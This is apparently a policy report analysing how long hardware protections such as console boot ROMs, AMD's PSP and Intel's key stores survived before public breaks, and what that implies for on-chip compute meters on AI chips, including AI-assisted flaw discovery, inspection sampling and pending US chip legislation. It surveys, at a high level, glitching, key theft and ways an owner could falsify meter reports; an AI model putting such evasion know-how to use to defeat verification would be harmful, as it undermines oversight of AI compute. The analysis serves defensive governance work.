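| AMD PSP, boot ROM's key check | March 2017 | August 2021 | 4.4 | No | The method is, but each chip needs its own glitch | Yes, with soldered wires |
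| Nvidia mining limiter | February 2021 | May 2022 | 1.2 | Unknown, because NiceHash kept its method secret | Yes, apart from two models | No |
| Xbox One, 2013 model, boot ROM | November 2013 | March 2026 | 12.3 | No | The method is, but each start needs new glitches | Yes, with soldered wires |
| Intel Apollo Lake, Fuse Encryption Key | September 2016 | March 2025 | 8.5 | No | Yes, one key for the whole family | Yes, to read each chip's encrypted secrets |
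| Intel DDR5 servers, attestation key | January 2023 | October 2025 | 2.8 | No | The method is, but each server has its own key | Yes, while recording memory traffic |

All five unpatchable breaks in the table also need physical access to each chip. An unpatchable break that ran entirely in software would be much worse for a metering scheme, but the table includes none. MSI's leaked Boot Guard keys came close, because nobody can change the fuses in machines already sold.

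### Where the clock starts and stops

Some of these figures depend heavily on the start date. Nvidia was selling the Tegra X1 in its own Shield streaming box by May 2015, almost three years before hackers published the boot ROM flaw. The Switch, which uses the same chip, launched only 13 months before the flaw was published. The shorter figure is probably the better guide to how long the chip's protections lasted once many people wanted to break them. The longer figure is relevant to new AI chips that reuse an existing security coprocessor, because attackers may have been studying that coprocessor for years before the first metered chip goes on sale.

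AMD's figure varies even more. The 2021 glitch worked on three generations of chips. The oldest had been on sale since March 2017, while Epyc server chips of the newest, Zen 3, had been on sale for about five months. Buhren and colleagues borrowed part of their method from VoltPillager, an earlier attack that attached wires to the same voltage-control connection in Intel machines. A new chip can therefore be vulnerable at launch to methods that researchers developed on an older or rival product.

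These durations also depend on which defeat is counted. In March 2018, CTS Labs announced its Masterkey flaws, which let altered firmware pass the PSP's checks. If they count as the first break, AMD's protection lasted one year instead of 4.4. Nvidia's mining limiter lasted 1.2 years until the full workaround, but less than three weeks until Nvidia released a driver that switched it off.

Flaws are also discovered before they are published. Intel knew about the Management Engine flaw almost five months before it published a fix, and the Switch's hackers held back their findings while manufacturers prepared. Each figure in the table is therefore an upper limit on how long the protection kept everybody out.

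### A simple survival estimate

Suppose that every product faces the same risk of a public break in every year it is on sale. The best estimate of that yearly risk, λ, is the number of breaks divided by the total years of exposure. For the first five products in the table:

λ = 5 / (2.3 + 1.1 + 4.4 + 1.2 + 12.3) = 5 / 21.3 ≈ 0.23 a year

The chance that a product is still unbroken after t years is then:

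S(t) = e^(−λt)

The median time to a break would be ln 2 / λ, or about 3.0 years. At this rate, 79% of products would last one year, 49% three years and 31% five.

This calculation excludes the two Intel key extractions because it already includes Intel's products. The next table shows the results with them included and with several other changes.

| Version of the calculation | Breaks | Years of exposure | Median, in years |
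|---|---|---|---|
| First five products | 5 | 21.3 | 3.0 |
| Tegra X1's clock starts with the Shield | 5 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| Masterkey counts as AMD's first break, and the mistaken driver as the limiter's | 5 | 16.8 | 2.3 |
| Both Intel key extractions added | 7 | 32.6 | 3.2 |
| Xbox One left out | 4 | 9.0 | 1.6 |
| Xbox One S added as unbroken | 5 | 31.6 | 4.4 |
| Xbox One S, Xbox One X and Switch 2 boot ROM added as unbroken | 5 | 42.2 | 5.9 |

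Changing the clock moves the median by less than a year, but changing which products are included moves it from 1.6 years to 5.9. The result depends largely on the Xbox One, which accounts for more than half of the exposure in the first version.

Five breaks are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if the five products were a fair sample and the risk were constant over time, the 95% confidence interval for the median would run from about 1.4 to 9.1 years. That interval accounts only for sampling error, and the way these products were selected is a bigger problem.

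### Products that nobody has broken in public

The first five products are in the table because somebody broke them. Selecting products this way makes protections look weaker than they are, because it excludes designs that resisted every attack. The usual correction is to add unbroken products, which contribute years of exposure but no breaks.

Microsoft's later consoles are the best candidates to add. The 2026 attack doesn't work on the Xbox One S, which went on sale in August 2016, or the One X, which went on sale in November 2017. Together they add more than 19 years of exposure. But they come from the same company and have similar defences, and hackers have the same weak incentive to break them, so counting them separately gives Microsoft's design a great deal of weight.

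The Switch 2 provides only a year and a half of evidence. No one has publicly broken its boot ROM, but its operating system was broken after sixteen months.

Nvidia's H100, on sale since late 2022, would be the most useful addition because it is the closest existing product to a metered AI chip. How to count it is debatable, because in 2025 researchers got unprotected work past Nvidia's attestation by forging the host processor's half of the evidence, without attacking the GPU's own keys. The protection lasted about three years for a verifier who relied on both halves, but the attack was not a break for one who relied only on the GPU's identity key.

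Differences in incentive are harder to correct for. Miners and Switch owners had more to gain from breaking the protections than Xbox One owners did. A product's survival through years when hardly anyone attacks it is little evidence of its strength, but the formula counts those years the same as years of intense effort.

A large AI developer or a state would have more money than any of these attackers and more to gain from hidden work, so protections on AI chips might fail sooner than the table suggests. They might also last longer, because the table leaves out products that haven't been broken. The record doesn't show which effect is larger.

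### Flaws that stayed hidden for years

The table omits unpublished breaks. These can't be counted, but the age of some flaws at discovery shows how long someone could have secretly known about them.

Bryant lists several flaws in AMD's products. One of them, SinkClose, lets someone who already has high privileges take over System Management Mode, a processor mode that runs beneath the operating system. Researchers disclosed SinkClose in 2024, but it affects AMD platforms going back to 2006, so it went unpublished for about 18 years.

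EntrySign, a flaw that Google researchers disclosed in March 2025, affects all five generations of AMD's Zen processors, the first of which was eight years old by then. It lets an attacker forge microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor works. AMD had checked the key behind its microcode signatures with an unsuitable cryptographic function, which relied on a secret shared across processors. On the first four generations, that secret was an example key printed in a US government standard. Anyone who had noticed this could have exploited the flaw years earlier without disclosing it.

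A third flaw was in the PSP itself. Researchers at ETH Zurich showed in October 2025 that a malicious hypervisor could alter a table that guards virtual machines' memory, because the PSP left the table exposed for a moment while setting it up. AMD had introduced the protection with its third-generation Epyc chips in 2021.

Bryant works for Intel and is writing about a competitor, and the article's selection of flaws reflects that. The article also reports that Intel fixed 21 hardware vulnerabilities in its own products in 2024, all found by its own staff. Outsiders therefore discover only a small part of what a well-funded team with access to the designs can find. Intel's engineers had advantages that an attacker would lack, including the design files, but a state could gain some of them by stealing those files, as Lapsus$ stole confidential material from Nvidia.

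These cases cannot show how long hidden flaws last on average, because a flaw that lasted 18 years is news and one fixed after a month usually isn't. They do show that a long period without a published break, such as ten years, is weak evidence of safety, because a verifier could not tell whether nobody had found a flaw or somebody had found one and kept it secret.

### Where AI saves an attacker work

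The survival formula assumes that the risk is the same every year. That assumption is doubtful because AI can help attackers, though it helps more with some parts of an attack on a chip than with others.

Working out what undocumented code does has become much quicker. Hobbyists who rebuild video games' source code from the finished programs used to need years for a game of moderate size. In October 2026 decomp.dev, a site that tracked their progress, announced that it was closing because models such as GPT-6 Astra had made the work so easy that its community had fallen apart (Koebler, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, 2026). The site's administrator still thought good results needed human guidance and review.

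Those hobbyists start with a complete copy of the program, but someone attacking a boot ROM first has to get the code out of the chip, and AI decompilation doesn't help with that. A boot ROM also contains little code to read. Faster decompilation matters more for the megabytes of updatable firmware that a security coprocessor loads later.

AI has also found old mistakes in start-up code. Most server makers base the firmware that starts the main processor on EDK II, an open-source project. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw that the company found in EDK II with an internal research model. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reported that Google had found the same flaw independently.

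ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reports that a programmer introduced the bug in April 2008 and that Google's AI review system flagged it in May 2026. Anthropic's model found it in early September by reading the source code. The bug is a wrong length calculation that lets incoming network data overflow a fixed space in memory, and it closely resembles the flaws in the Management Engine and the Tegra X1. Google's engineers used it to start an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot enabled.

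The flaw sat in public code for 18 years and was then discovered twice, separately, within about four months, which looks more like a change in the rate of discovery than a coincidence. Anyone can read that code and manufacturers can patch it, so the discoveries do not show that AI can break a boot ROM nobody has extracted. But once an attacker has a copy of the ROM, a model can now find the kind of mistake that was in the Tegra X1's USB driver.

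### Attacks on the cryptography

The attackers behind the breaks in the table overflowed a buffer, glitched a check or read a key stored where it should not have been. None of them defeated a signature scheme mathematically, though work at Anthropic raises the possibility that the mathematics could also fail.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme entered in a US government competition for methods that quantum computers could not break. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. The model found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK's keys, and using it cut the expected work of breaking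 the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

No product used HAWK, attacks on its larger keys remain impractical, and the attack method does not carry over to other candidates in the competition. Anthropic's second result was a faster attack on the widely used cipher AES. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it applies only to a version with seven of the usual ten rounds and needs an impossible amount of data.

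The timing of such a discovery matters most for a boot ROM, because the manufacturer cannot replace the signature scheme after production. If designers chose a new scheme and someone found a practical attack two years later, the attacker could sign firmware for every chip of that design without touching any of them. This would be an unpatchable software break, and the table has no example of one. Requiring two signatures with different algorithms, as the Xbox One does, would be a good defence.

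### Stolen keys and work at the bench

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack simulated company networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into its hardest network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network had strong security controls, and nobody had planted a way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools.

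The test targeted Windows systems, so it isn't direct evidence about chips. The conditions also favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were responding, and a router setting gave the models better access than AISI intended. AISI had also turned off the network's closest equivalent to a security coprocessor, a Windows feature that uses the processor's hardware to isolate secrets, because it did not work well in the simulation.

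The result is more relevant to the theft of signing keys. Lapsus$ and Money Message got their keys by breaking into company networks. A chipmaker that keeps its firmware-signing key on an isolated machine is at much less risk from such break-ins, but many companies in the supply chain hold keys of their own, as MSI's leak showed.

Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking skills, describes tests closer to the hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Its FrontierCyber suite asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "elite" category. The scores combine software and hardware targets, so they don't show how well GPT-6 Astra would do against a chip alone.

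AI cannot skip the physical work of glitching. Somebody has to solder the wires, and every attempt takes as long as the chip needs to restart. But AI can write the control software, interpret power measurements and choose which settings to try next, and the Switch 2 jailbreak showed that a model can already operate real hardware. These skills could speed up the development of attacks like the one on the Xbox One, which took two years. They would do much less to reduce the hours of labour needed to repeat an attack on every chip in a cluster, unless the model found a software attack that made that labour unnecessary.

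A model maker's safeguards would not reliably stop a hostile owner from using AI to hack the chips, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. The owner of an AI cluster would have plenty of computing power to do so. AISI found that open-weight models, which trailed the leading models in hacking ability by six to ten months in 2025, had since narrowed the gap. It cautioned that they might not match the leading models' most recent jumps.

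### If the risk keeps rising

AISI measures progress by how long a human expert would need to do the security tasks that a model can complete. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Doubling every 4.7 months is nearly a sixfold increase each year.

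Nobody has measured how this affects how often chips are broken, and there is no reason to expect the yearly risk to grow sixfold too. But even much smaller growth would shorten the median time to a break. If the risk started at 0.23 a year, the median would fall from 3.0 years to 2.0 if the risk doubled every two years, and to 1.6 if it doubled every year.

Defenders can slow or reverse this growth because they have the same tools. Microsoft used its Security Copilot to search for flaws in three open-source bootloaders (programs that load the operating system) and estimated that this saved its team about a week of manual review. Anthropic helped patch the EDK II flaw, and it expects designers to use AI to check new cryptographic schemes before deployment. A chipmaker also has an initial advantage because it has the source code and circuit designs that an attacker must reconstruct.

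Defenders will find it harder to test for glitches. Semiconductor Engineering says that reproducing an attack like the one on the Xbox One is far beyond most development teams, but argues that manufacturers should test for such faults before attackers do.

Defenders can search updatable firmware for flaws again each time a better AI model comes out, though the fixes take time to arrive. Anthropic warned that the EDK II patch could take months to reach machines in use. Engineers have to finish searching a boot ROM before the chip is manufactured. If they check a design with the models of 2026 and start selling the chip in 2028, the first chips would reach the end of a three-year service life in 2031. The engineers would have to hope that the models available by then could not find a flaw they had missed.

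## What the record means for metering AI chips

A compute meter could give a verifier false totals in four main ways, each with a close precedent in another product. The meter's firmware could under-report the count, its owner could restore an old log, someone could sign false records outside the chip with its attestation key, or a thief with the manufacturer's signing key could approve altered firmware.

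| Failure of the meter | Closest precedent | Can a verifier trust chips already sold again? |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware under-reports the count | Unsigned code on Intel's Management Engine (2017) and altered firmware on AMD's PSP (2021) | Yes, if the flaw is in updatable firmware and the hardware blocks rollback. No, if it is in the boot ROM |
| The owner restores an earlier total | Replayed PIN counters on AMD and Intel laptops (2026) | Yes, if new firmware can check the counter properly. If the flash chip leaks its key, only after someone replaces that chip |
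| The attestation key signs records elsewhere | Keys extracted from AMD's Epyc chips (2019 and 2021) and Intel's servers (2025) | Not for a chip whose fused secret has leaked. Others stay trustworthy only if the owner cannot repeat the extraction on them |
| A thief signs firmware as the manufacturer | MSI's leaked Boot Guard keys (2023) | No, unless the designers built in a replacement key |

A verifier can recover from a flaw if some part of the chip beneath the flaw still works. For example, a sound boot ROM can give corrected firmware a new key, which lets the verifier distinguish a repaired chip from a compromised one. Nothing beneath the boot ROM can do the same when the boot ROM itself is flawed.

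The precedents also show what designers have to prevent. Code that reads the owner's files or messages should have no access to the count or the attestation key. The chip should keep at least a rough total in its own silicon, out of the owner's reach. No software, including approved firmware, should be able to read the key, and the key should sign only totals from inside the protected part. No single organisation should hold every key needed to approve new firmware.

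Even a successful repair restores trust only in later reports. Suppose a metered chip goes on sale in 2028 and researchers publish a firmware flaw in 2030. After an update, the verifier can believe next week's total, but it cannot tell whether the totals from the previous two years were true. It could check them only against evidence collected outside the chip since 2028, such as electricity readings, while the meter still seemed to work.

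### How AI chips differ from consoles

Nintendo had sold almost 18 million Switches when hackers published the boot ROM flaw, and it could not visit their owners. AI chips are far fewer. O'Gara and colleagues report that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. They are also much more expensive than consoles, and developers of the largest models keep them together in big buildings. Ansari rates physical inspection of such sites as possible today, though it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous.

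Evasion also has to happen on a large scale to be useful. An owner who wants to hide a fifth of a 100,000-chip cluster's work has to disable 20,000 meters or falsify part of the count on many more. If the attack requires physical access, a team of technicians would need weeks to carry it out, and any of them could reveal it.

Ansari argues that attacks requiring chip laboratory tools do not scale, because editing or probing thousands of chips one by one would be too expensive to be plausible, even for a state. This argument is convincing for attacks that use electron microscopes and ion beams, but the voltage glitches on AMD's PSP and the TEE.fail attack on Intel's servers needed only cheap equipment.

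By a rough calculation, the labour of defeating the meters might matter little. Suppose an hour of computing on one AI chip is worth $2, and defeating its meter takes an hour of a technician's time at $100. The attack pays for itself after 50 hours of hidden work. For 100,000 chips, the labour would cost $10 million, while a year of the cluster's computing would be worth about $1.75 billion. The owner would also have to pay for the research, but only once. At these prices, the risk of discovery is a much better deterrent than the expense.

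AI chips are also harder to trace than their price suggests. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. A meter on a smuggled chip is useful only if the chip must still report to someone.

The comparison with consoles understates the danger in other ways. A state that owns a cluster can keep witnesses quiet, refuse inspections and employ better attackers than any group of hobbyists. It might also tamper with chips before they reach a data centre. Ansari considers such tampering the more serious threat from states, because a backdoor added during design, manufacture or packaging would be in every chip of a production run. A software break that works on a whole class of chips, like the two TPM flaws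 of August 2026, would also spare attackers from having to break chips one at a time.

### False records that look genuine

A broken meter can be harder to notice than a broken lock because it can keep sending well-formed, correctly signed reports. A verifier who believes those reports may be worse off than one who knows there is no meter.

The harm from a failed meter depends on how the verifier uses its reports. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable monitoring could reduce the need for export controls, because a government that knows what chips are doing may worry less about where they are. They add that the government would need extremely high confidence in the monitoring and would probably still want other safeguards. If it relaxed its controls and the meters then failed, the chips would already be abroad.

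The verifier's estimate of the meter's reliability matters as much as the reliability itself. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that an owner is cheating. An honest owner always sends a clean report, while a cheating owner can send one only by secretly breaking the meter, which succeeds 30% of the time. After a clean report, the chance that the owner is cheating is:

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90) ≈ 3%

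The report has lowered the verifier's estimate of the chance of cheating from 10% to 3%. But if the verifier wrongly believes that only 1% of attempts to break the meter succeed, it will put that chance at 0.1%, about thirty times too low. A weak meter is therefore still worth having if the verifier knows it is weak, but cancelling inspections because of it is dangerous.

### What the proposals would have to withstand

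CNAS recommended in 2024 that chipmakers harden AI chips in stages, with tamper evidence before full tamper resistance. This order makes sense where inspectors can visit. But a seal on the chip's package would not have revealed the glitches on AMD's PSP, which came through the motherboard, or the TEE.fail attack, which took place at a memory slot. Positive Technologies' 2021 attack did not even alter the board. Tamper evidence would have to cover the whole server, and some attacks would still leave no trace.

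O'Gara and colleagues set a higher standard, calling for protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. Their report came out of an August 2024 workshop with researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They present this protection as an open research problem and argue that the research cannot wait until governments decide they need it, because new hardware takes so long to design and deploy.

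James Petrie's 2025 proposal relies on redundancy. As Ansari describes it, the designer spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. Every block has a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the block disables the circuitry it controls until it receives a new signed licence. One block uses about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

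To remove these blocks physically, an attacker would have to alter thousands of them in every chip. The design also avoids the problem of silent meters, because a chip that stops receiving licences stops working. But all 10,000 copies of the block would have the same design mistakes. The public key that checks licences is fixed in the silicon, so anyone who stole the matching secret key could license every chip indefinitely. As with MSI's leaked keys, nobody could replace the key. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough once designers add glitch detectors and protection against attacks that measure power use.

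Petrie and colleagues have proposed another design, FlexHEG, which puts one "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. The processor would monitor the instructions and data entering and leaving the chip, and erase its secrets if somebody opened the enclosure. A single enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but one successful break defeats all of its protections. According to Ansari, FlexHEG's designers expect strong physical security to take several years and accept that early versions may be less secure.

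Ansari would match the design to the adversary. Domestic regulators dealing with cooperative companies could adapt the counters that chips already have, while an international agreement would need something like the guarantee processor. The paper sorts adversaries into three tiers:

- Commercial companies would mostly attack firmware and software, and existing protections could in principle stop them.
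- Well-resourced groups that are not states could also glitch chips or measure their power use to extract keys.
- States could cut into chips and edit their circuits, so the aim should be to make tampering detectable.

Voltage glitching probably belongs in the lowest tier. Team Xecuter sold it to console owners as a finished product. Any company that runs an AI cluster could afford the equipment and hire people who know how to use it. Fear of prosecution might deter the company, but a regulator should not assume it lacks the ability.

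Sceptics compare hardware controls on AI to copy protection, which has to work in the hands of the people it restricts and has usually failed. Most of the breaks since 2009 support the sceptics, and Nvidia's own mining limiter lasted little more than a year. Unlike a film, which anyone can copy for almost nothing once someone removes its protection, hidden computing still needs chips, each with its own meter. But hidden computing can produce a trained AI model, which is as easy to copy as a film, so a meter that fails for the few months of one large training run has failed at its main purpose.

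Mueller, a critic, raises a broader objection that Ansari regards as the strongest sceptical position. Mueller argues that AI computing is ordinary distributed computing, so controlling it would require controlling computers in general. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on machines on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest clusters. If they can, an owner could use chips without meters instead of tampering with metered ones.

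Nvidia opposes some of these ideas for a different reason. In August 2025 it publicly rejected kill switches and backdoors in its chips, saying that hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. The Management Engine's record partly supports this argument. Intel added remote management for IT departments, and a login bug let strangers use it too. The objection applies directly to Petrie's blocks, which can stop a chip. It applies less to a meter that only counts and reports, although the meter's firmware and debugging modes would still give attackers more targets.

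### Time to build and time to break

CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and Ansari cites another four years for them to spread widely enough. If the work began in January 2027, metered chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

No single design would have to survive that long, because manufacturers release new generations and could fix known flaws in each. But if a manufacturer sells one design for two years and each chip works for three, that design has to hold for five years from its first sale. With the median of 3.0 years from the simple survival estimate, 31% of designs would have no publicly known break after five years. With the more favourable median of 5.9 years, 55% would have none. If the risk starts at the rate implied by the 3.0-year median and AI doubles it every two years, 4% would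 have none.

These percentages are rough, and a public break does not always give an owner a practical way to cheat. Still, under most of these assumptions, a scheme that works only if nobody breaks its chips during their service life would depend on luck.

Waiting for a better design is also risky. Governments could require a meter in every advanced AI chip today because TSMC, Samsung and Intel make nearly all advanced processors. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last, since China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. If other manufacturers catch up before a perfect meter is ready, it might go into only some of the chips that matter.

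### Measures that would keep a meter trustworthy for longer

**Unique keys.** Each chip should have its own secret, and no shared key should protect a whole generation's secrets the way Intel's Fuse Encryption Key did. The owner then has to repeat an attack on every chip, which takes time and creates more chances of discovery. Ansari mentions physical unclonable functions, circuits that derive an identity from tiny manufacturing differences, as a possible source of such secrets, though they need more research.

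**Forced updates.** A verifier can refuse reports from old firmware, but it then needs a rule for chips that have stopped reporting. The simplest rule is to assume that such a chip ran at full speed the whole time, so its owner gains nothing by refusing an update. A report from the research organisation RAND describes a stricter option, a licence that expires and leaves the chip with 1% of its normal performance. This would work on an owner who ignores the verifier, but Nvidia rejects this kind of remote control and importing countries would resent it. FlexHEG's designers suggest requiring all or most of a defined set of governments to approve each licence, which could reduce any one country's control. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

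**Replaceable algorithms and keys.** Designers could require two signatures made with different algorithms, as the Xbox One does, and leave room in the fuses for replacement keys. Each addition puts more code in the boot ROM, which nobody can correct once the chip is made, and a replacement procedure gives attackers something new to try. However, the Xbox One's boot ROM checks two signatures and is still small.

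**Random inspection.** Inspectors do not need to examine a whole cluster. If the owner has altered a share f of the chips, and an examination detects a share d of the altered ones, the chance of catching at least one in a random sample of n is:

P = 1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ

The table shows how many chips inspectors would have to examine for a 99% chance of finding tampering in a large cluster.

| Share of chips altered | If every alteration leaves detectable traces | If half of them do |
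|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21 | 44 |
| 10% | 44 | 90 |
| 1% | 459 | 919 |

Even if the examination destroyed the chips, losing 90 out of 100,000 would be acceptable. Sampling works well because an owner has to alter many chips to hide much work. It can't detect an attack that leaves no trace, because d is then zero and no sample is large enough. The inspectors also have to choose the chips themselves and arrive at short notice, before the owner can replace altered boards with clean ones.

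Electricity use gives the verifier evidence that does not come from the chips. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, uses one kilowatt, a cluster of 100,000 draws 100 megawatts at full load. The owner could not easily explain that draw if the chips' meters recorded an idle week. The verifier would need its own instruments on the electricity supply, including any generators on the site.

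Power readings can expose a reported computing total that is wrong by half, but probably not one that is wrong by 2%. Training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, or 0.15% of the load of a 100-megawatt cluster. Power readings also cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and no published study has measured how often they would raise a false alarm.

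**Bounties.** A scheme could give outside researchers sample chips and full documentation before the first sale, and pay them for flaws. No bounty would match what a hidden training run is worth to a state, but it only has to get someone else to find the same flaw and report it. Two groups can find the same flaw independently, as Google and Anthropic did with the EDK II bug within months of each other. If researchers were regularly paid well to attack a chip, its survival would also mean more than the Xbox One's, which was partly due to a lack of interest. FlexHEG's designers similarly recommend open-source security components so that outsiders can check them.

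**A planned expiry date.** Regulators could decide in advance when they will stop relying on a design's reports. With a constant yearly risk λ, the time for which a design has at least an 80% chance of remaining unbroken is:

T = −ln(0.8) / λ

This gives about 11 months at the higher of the two risk estimates and 23 months at the lower, both shorter than a chip's three-year working life. The period would have to start when the design first goes on sale, because attackers can begin work on the first chip delivered. A chip bought a year later would have a shorter trusted life than one bought on the first day.

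Chips could keep running after the expiry date, but the verifier would treat the meter's totals as the owner's own declaration and rely more on inspections and power readings. Owners would know this when they bought the chips, and would have a reason to replace old ones. The verifier could also tighten its checks without first having to prove that a design was broken.

### What the law requires

Governments already base some rules on the amount of computing used, but they rely on developers' own figures. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to check such figures.

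The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is the closest American proposal to a rule for on-chip security. It concerns where chips are and would not require them to count their work. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of that version becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, such as regular audits at the customer's site. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random, so an owner could prepare for them.

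The bill is about to become part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July to add three export-control measures to the act. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported the plan on 3 December (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) names the three measures as the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, and reports that Scott's approval was the last needed to attach them. Congress had not passed the package by 5 December.

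In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could track its chips, though they never put this in writing.

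Nvidia has since taken some steps on its own. On 30 November it announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, roughly the number in one frontier cluster. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that its products are still there.

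The software estimates a chip's location partly from delays in communication, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The principle is that no signal travels faster than light. If a server sends a challenge and receives the signed answer after time t, the device that answered is at most this far away:

d = ct / 2

Here c is the speed of light, so a reply within one millisecond puts the device within 150 kilometres. Network delays make the estimate less precise. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes location verification as a key proposal for enforcing export controls. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia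 or China, but not which building it is in.

A location check of this kind depends on the same attestation key as a compute meter. The delay shows where the key is, which is also where the chip is unless someone has copied the key. Someone who copied it could ship the chip elsewhere and leave a computer in the permitted country to answer the challenges. If the Commerce Department chooses signed location checks, chipmakers will have to protect these keys from owners as well as from strangers, and a later meter could use the same protection. If it chooses audits or inventories, chipmakers can comply without changing the chips.
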